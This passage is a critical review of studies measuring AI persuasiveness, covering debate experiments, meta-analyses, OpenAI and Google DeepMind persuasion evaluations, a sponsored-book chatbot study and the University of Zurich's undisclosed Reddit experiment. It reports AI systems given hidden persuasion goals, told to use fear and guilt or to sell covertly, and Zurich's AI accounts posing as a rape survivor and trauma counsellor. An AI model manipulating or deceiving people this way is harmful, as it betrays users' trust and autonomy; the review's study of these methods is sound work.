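*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known earlier result. Nine hundred Americans from Prolific held short online debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or one another. The human opponents were ordinary participants who argued a randomly assigned side. They earned about $11.80 an hour and had three or four minutes for each stage of the debate. Some opponents, human and AI, received the other person's age, sex, education and similar details.

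GPT-4 without those details did not significantly outperform humans. When GPT-4 had them, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human who had no details. The paper also reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, which is the same odds converted to a percentage (1.81 / 2.81). That figure excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive, which are likely to be common on a five-point scale, so GPT-4 may have won well under 64% of all comparisons.

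The experiment had no control group, and in most conditions people moved away from their opponent's position, perhaps because they had just spent ten minutes defending the other side. The only exception was debates against GPT-4 with personal details. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of debate went better for the persuader than another, but not how much either persuaded people.

*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew the main support for many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 won because it could tailor its arguments. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal details than without them (p = 0.04). The correct figure is p = 0.07, with an interval from 3% lower odds to 128% higher. Tailoring may still help, but the fact that GPT-4 beat humans only when it had personal details is not enough to show it.

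Length was unequal here too, but this time the humans wrote more, while GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. Without personal details, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as ordinary people. That fits the idea that AI gets much of its advantage from writing more, although GPT-4 was also weaker than the models that faced the debaters.

Salvi and colleagues asked people to guess whether their opponent was a human or an AI. People recognised humans 52% of the time, which the paper describes as no better than chance, but they called GPT-4 human only about 25% of the time. That gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a bias towards answering "AI" (c of about +0.3). People who thought they had faced an AI also moved further towards their opponent's side. That belief may have made it easier to concede, or a strong argument may have made people suspect an AI.

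Some earlier researchers did use stronger humans, though not in live conversation. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, compared written messages from GPT-4 with those from persuasion experts. With 4,955 participants, GPT-4 rivalled the experts and beat them on some issues. Because the comparison used single messages, GPT-4 could not use its speed to send more messages than the experts.

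Chen and colleagues compared their chatbot with videos. A three-minute film of a teacher, chosen because it had worked well before, moved people by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the chatbot moved them by 0.36. Five weeks later the effects were 0.20 and 0.21. In a second experiment, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds moved people slightly more than a newer chatbot did, by 0.06 points. This comparison helps a campaign decide what to spend money on, but the chatbot and the advertisements differed in both medium and length, since the chatbot held several rounds of conversation and the advertisements lasted a minute at most.

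Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found no overall difference between AI and humans. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) covered 121 experiments with 53,977 people. Its "AI agents" included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, and the outcomes ranged from impressions of a message to behaviour. According to a summary by City University of Hong Kong, humans kept an advantage in people's perceptions and intentions, particularly among those aged 25 to 40. An average over such different roles has no single human baseline, and most of the research predates today's chatbots.

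*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) used much stricter criteria and kept only seven studies, with 12 comparisons between language models and humans. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, but the individual results varied far more than chance would produce. The human side includes Salvi's debaters, the paid persuaders in Liu and colleagues' quiz, Chen's videos and advertisements, and the writers of propaganda and vaccination messages. The AI side runs from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An average over such a mixture doesn't predict how a particular AI will do against particular humans.

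Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by the type of model, the topic and whether there was a conversation. Together these factors accounted for 82% of it, but the analysis estimates six parameters from 12 results. They also found that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models in otherwise similar experiments. That is hard to believe and suggests that the analysis is fitting noise, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

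The results of the later experiments with debaters fall well outside the meta-analysis's interval. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr equate 3.7 points on their 100-point scale with 0.15 standard deviations. If the scales are comparable, the AI's 6-point lead over uncoached debaters is about 0.24 standard deviations. The AI systems in these experiments were newer, and their instructions came from earlier research on what persuades people. They could also write at length, whereas seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single message.

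## Developers' persuasion tests and studies on live platforms

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have compared their models with substitutes for debaters and canvassers, such as old forum posts, short written arguments or other models. These are easier to obtain, whereas hiring people to compete with every new model would be slow and expensive.

### A percentile among Reddit replies

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, a safety report that accompanied a new model in early 2025, describes a test based on this forum. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models reply to the same posts. People then gave 3,000 ratings of single replies, scoring persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

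The score is the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini scored about 80–90%, which OpenAI described as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. If ties count as half, the score is the area under the ROC curve, and 80–90% corresponds to a d′ of 1.2 to 1.8 between the ratings of AI and human replies.

The percentile ranks replies rather than people, so a good debater might also beat 85% of the replies on a forum where many people write in a hurry. The result depends on which human replies OpenAI used, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how it chose them. If those replies had earned deltas, the baseline was fairly strong.

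OpenAI reserved the label "superhuman" for scores well above the 95th percentile, but disagreement among raters makes such scores hard to reach. If an AI's replies were really better than human ones 95% of the time, but raters' personal tastes added as much variation to the ratings as reply quality did, the AI would score only about 88%, which is within the range OpenAI reported.

OpenAI used the test again in its *Deep research System Card* of 25 February 2025, again with scores of 80–90%, but wrote that it was reconsidering its approach. It explained that real influence operations often involve repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a single reply can't capture. Two days later, OpenAI left the test out of its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, which listed only two persuasion tests, both simulated games with GPT-4o as the target. In one, the model plays a con artist who tries to get money out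 of GPT-4o, and in the other it tries to make GPT-4o say a secret codeword.

No human takes part in these games, so they can only be used to rank models by their success against one particular AI. The ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-4.5 got GPT-4o to pay most often, in 57% of conversations, by asking for as little as $2 or $3, but deep research, OpenAI's tool for long research tasks, collected the largest share of the available money (21%).

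In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks it tracks, including that they be measurable, severe and "instantaneous or irremediable", but doesn't explain which of them persuasion fails. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought the company might now regard persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models on the three remaining categories: cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement.

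### Finding an argument persuasive and being persuaded

The people who rated the ChangeMyView replies may never have held the opinion being challenged, and OpenAI didn't measure whether the replies changed their minds. A second test in the o3-mini card has the same weakness. People saw two short political messages from different models, both arguing for the same side, and picked the more persuasive one. o1's messages beat GPT-4o's 53.3% of the time.

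This is a two-alternative forced choice between arguments. A model could win every comparison without changing anyone's mind, because one message can be clearly better written than the other even when neither message is persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, makes the same point about ratings. It cites an experiment in which people rated AI-written messages as more effective than messages from doctors and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those ratings don't show that the AI's messages would change more people's behaviour.

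Health researchers often use ratings of perceived effectiveness to choose between drafts of a campaign, so they have studied how well these ratings predict real effects. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after correcting for unreliable measurement. It concluded that the ratings are valuable for developing campaigns.

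To compare an AI with a human, we need to know whether the message with the higher rating has the larger effect, and that correlation doesn't measure this. Some readers are more open than others to any message against smoking. They may rate every such message highly and also change their attitudes more, which produces a positive correlation across readers even if the message with the higher average rating changes attitudes less. In 151 comparisons between two messages, the higher-rated one was more effective only 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

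Measuring people's own attitudes or intentions works better. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* cites an analysis by O'Keefe of 317 studies that compared two messages. The same message did better on both attitudes and behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%), and on both intentions and behaviour in 102 of 109 (94%). These figures come from different sets of messages than the 58%, so it is uncertain how much better these measures work. Attitude change also does not always predict behaviour. In the petition experiments, the AI versions that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures.

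Ratings still have practical advantages, because rating a message takes a minute and a developer can have the same human replies rated again whenever it has a new model to test. In *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson O'Shea and colleagues compared perceived with actual effectiveness. They randomly assigned 1,514 US adolescents to watch either adverts against vaping or control videos, and surveyed them at three visits over three weeks.

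Ratings are also more sensitive. Suppose two chatbots differ by 3 points in their effect on attitudes, on a scale where people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. An experiment would need about 1,100 people per chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if it also measured attitudes beforehand. If readers prefer one chatbot's arguments 60% of the time, about 200 choices give the same chance of detecting that preference. Ratings are therefore a reasonable way to notice that a new model writes unusually convincing arguments, which would justify a proper experiment, but they are a poor basis for concluding that a model is no more persuasive than people and therefore safe.

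### Google DeepMind's flip cards

Google DeepMind measured changes in people's own beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Google DeepMind had already included some of the results in its safety reports on that model, so developers can include this kind of experiment in their routine documentation.

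Participants first rated their view of a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either chatted with the AI for at least five exchanges or read a set of flip cards. Afterwards they rated their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations that asked for donations.

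In every chat, the AI had a hidden goal of persuading the participant to favor one option. One version also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while the other had instructions not to deceive or invent facts. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Switched" is the share of people who moved to the promoted side after starting on the other. "Strengthened" is the share of those already on the promoted side, or neutral, who moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale.

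| Topic and outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Investment, switched | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Investment, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Supplements, switched | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Supplements, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which look larger than the differences in the table. The odds ratio for strengthened views on investment is 4.76, but people were 2.9 times as likely to strengthen their view after talking to the manipulative AI (49%) as after reading the cards (17%).

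The flip cards also favoured one side, so they aren't a neutral control, as a chat about gardening would be. The experiment can show whether the AI persuades people more than a few one-sided sentences do, but not how much either persuades them.

The choice of cards also affects comparisons between topics. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was highly effective in finance and least effective in health. Yet after talking to the manipulative AI, more people strengthened their view on supplements (59%) than on investments (49%). The AI had a large lead over the cards in finance partly because the finance cards did badly. They acknowledge this and suggest that the health cards were unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. The AI may also have been worse at discussing health, since participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on that topic.

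Measuring what manipulation adds requires comparing the two versions of the AI with each other. An automated judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of the policy messages from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of those from the other. The share of people who switched sides on policy differed by only about 3 points, which was not significant, so manipulation seems to have added little to ordinary argument on that topic. This didn't hold for supplements, where the share who switched was 14 points higher with the manipulative version. The automated judge was unreliable on difficult cases, agreeing with human raters on only 57% of them.

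The AI had smaller effects on what people did. About 40% signed a petition after talking to the manipulative AI, compared with 34% after the flip cards. In the investment task, 62% staked part of an extra bonus, compared with 52% with the cards. Everyone who staked money, including people who had rejected the AI's advice, staked it on the mix of funds they had chosen themselves, so the 10-point difference shows that the AI made people more willing to invest, but not that it directed their money to the fund it was promoting.

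Akbulut and colleagues also found large differences between India and the other two countries, and concluded that results from one region may not apply in another. The warning is sensible, but their tests don't show that the AI's advantage differed between countries, because they combined the experimental groups within each country and compared how often people changed their views or acted. If people in India are more willing to sign any petition, they will also sign more often after reading flip cards. To find out whether the AI's advantage is larger in one country, researchers would have to compare how much more persuasive it was than the flip cards in each.

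### Selling books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used several baselines. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with one of five leading AI models. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

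| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Top of each search page | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The persuasive chatbot led about 41 more people in 100 to choose a sponsored book than the 20 expected by chance. This difference is a good estimate of the chatbot's total effect because books were sponsored at random, so sponsorship was unrelated to their quality.

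The persuasive chatbot's lead over the search page was 38.8 points. That figure is useful to a shop choosing between the two, but it combines the effects of the chat format, the number of books displayed and the sales talk. Comparing the persuasive chatbot with the one that only listed sponsored books first removes most of these differences. The lead in that comparison was 34.4 points, which is the best measure of the effect of the instruction to persuade.

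Salvi and colleagues write that the AI "nearly triples" the rate for search placement. The ratio is correct, but search placement was a very weak comparison. Its rate was only 2.4 points above chance, and that gap could be random variation. As with the charity donations, the difference between the two rates is a safer summary than their ratio.

The experiment shows that persuasive AI sells much better than the search page it might replace. We can't tell from it whether AI sells better than people, because none of these baselines is a human salesperson. A bookseller who talked to each customer and wanted to sell certain titles might also get far above 22%.

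The stakes were also low. After choosing, participants could give up their book for $1, and between 61% and 70% did so in every group. Most people valued their choice at no more than a dollar, so the chatbot's success in redirecting those choices is a poor guide to how people would buy a car or a pension. The people it persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, so it didn't leave them noticeably less satisfied with their choice.

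The abstract reports that "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. The estimated reduction was 5.7 points, with a rough 95% interval from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase, so the labels may still have a useful effect. The researchers ran the labelled group a few weeks after the unlabelled group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

Only 22% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. The published figures imply that about 10% did so with the chatbot that just listed sponsored books first. If we count reports of bias as hits in the first group and false alarms in the second, d′ is about 0.5. People could tell the two chatbots apart to some extent, but they were very reluctant to call either one biased. Like some of the training with AI faces, a warning might make people more suspicious of both chatbots without making them better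 at telling the two apart.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on ChangeMyView

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI-controlled accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView. The researchers counted a comment as persuasive if the original poster awarded it a delta.

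This measure is much closer to real persuasion than OpenAI's ratings because the person who held the opinion decides whether it has changed, and nobody pays them to read the argument. But they can award a delta for a small change of view, and it doesn't measure what they believe a month later.

According to the researchers' draft paper, AI comments tailored to the poster's personal details earned deltas 18% of the time and untailored ones 17%. Comments from a model trained on earlier successful replies earned them 9% of the time. The human baseline was about 3%, so the draft described the AI as three to six times as persuasive as people.

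The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment, but not to AI or human comments. The human success rate comes from whatever users chose to write, including hasty replies and comments that arrived after the poster had stopped reading. If half of those comments could not have changed the poster's mind, the rate for the rest would be 6%, and the best AI's advantage would fall from six times to three. A better design would also have left some posts without AI comments, to test whether the AI changed more minds overall or only won deltas that human replies would otherwise have earned.

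The AI also lied about who it was, claiming in different comments to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Human users can lie too, but comparing invented personal experience with mostly honest replies doesn't show who argues better.

The experiment caused an outcry when the forum's moderators made it public in April 2025. Users had not consented, the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers had used another AI model to infer personal details from people's posting histories. The researchers replied that telling users would have made the experiment impossible, and that they had checked each comment for harmful content before posting it. Their defence explains the secrecy but doesn't justify lying about rape to people who had come for an honest argument. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit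 announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The ethical failings have made the numbers very hard to check, though they don't make them wrong. Without a published paper and data, outsiders can't examine how the researchers selected the human comments or treated posts that users later deleted. No one can repeat the experiment in the same way without deceiving people again. It is reasonable to conclude that AI comments can win deltas from people who don't suspect an AI, but the claim that they do so three to six times as often as human comments is much less certain.
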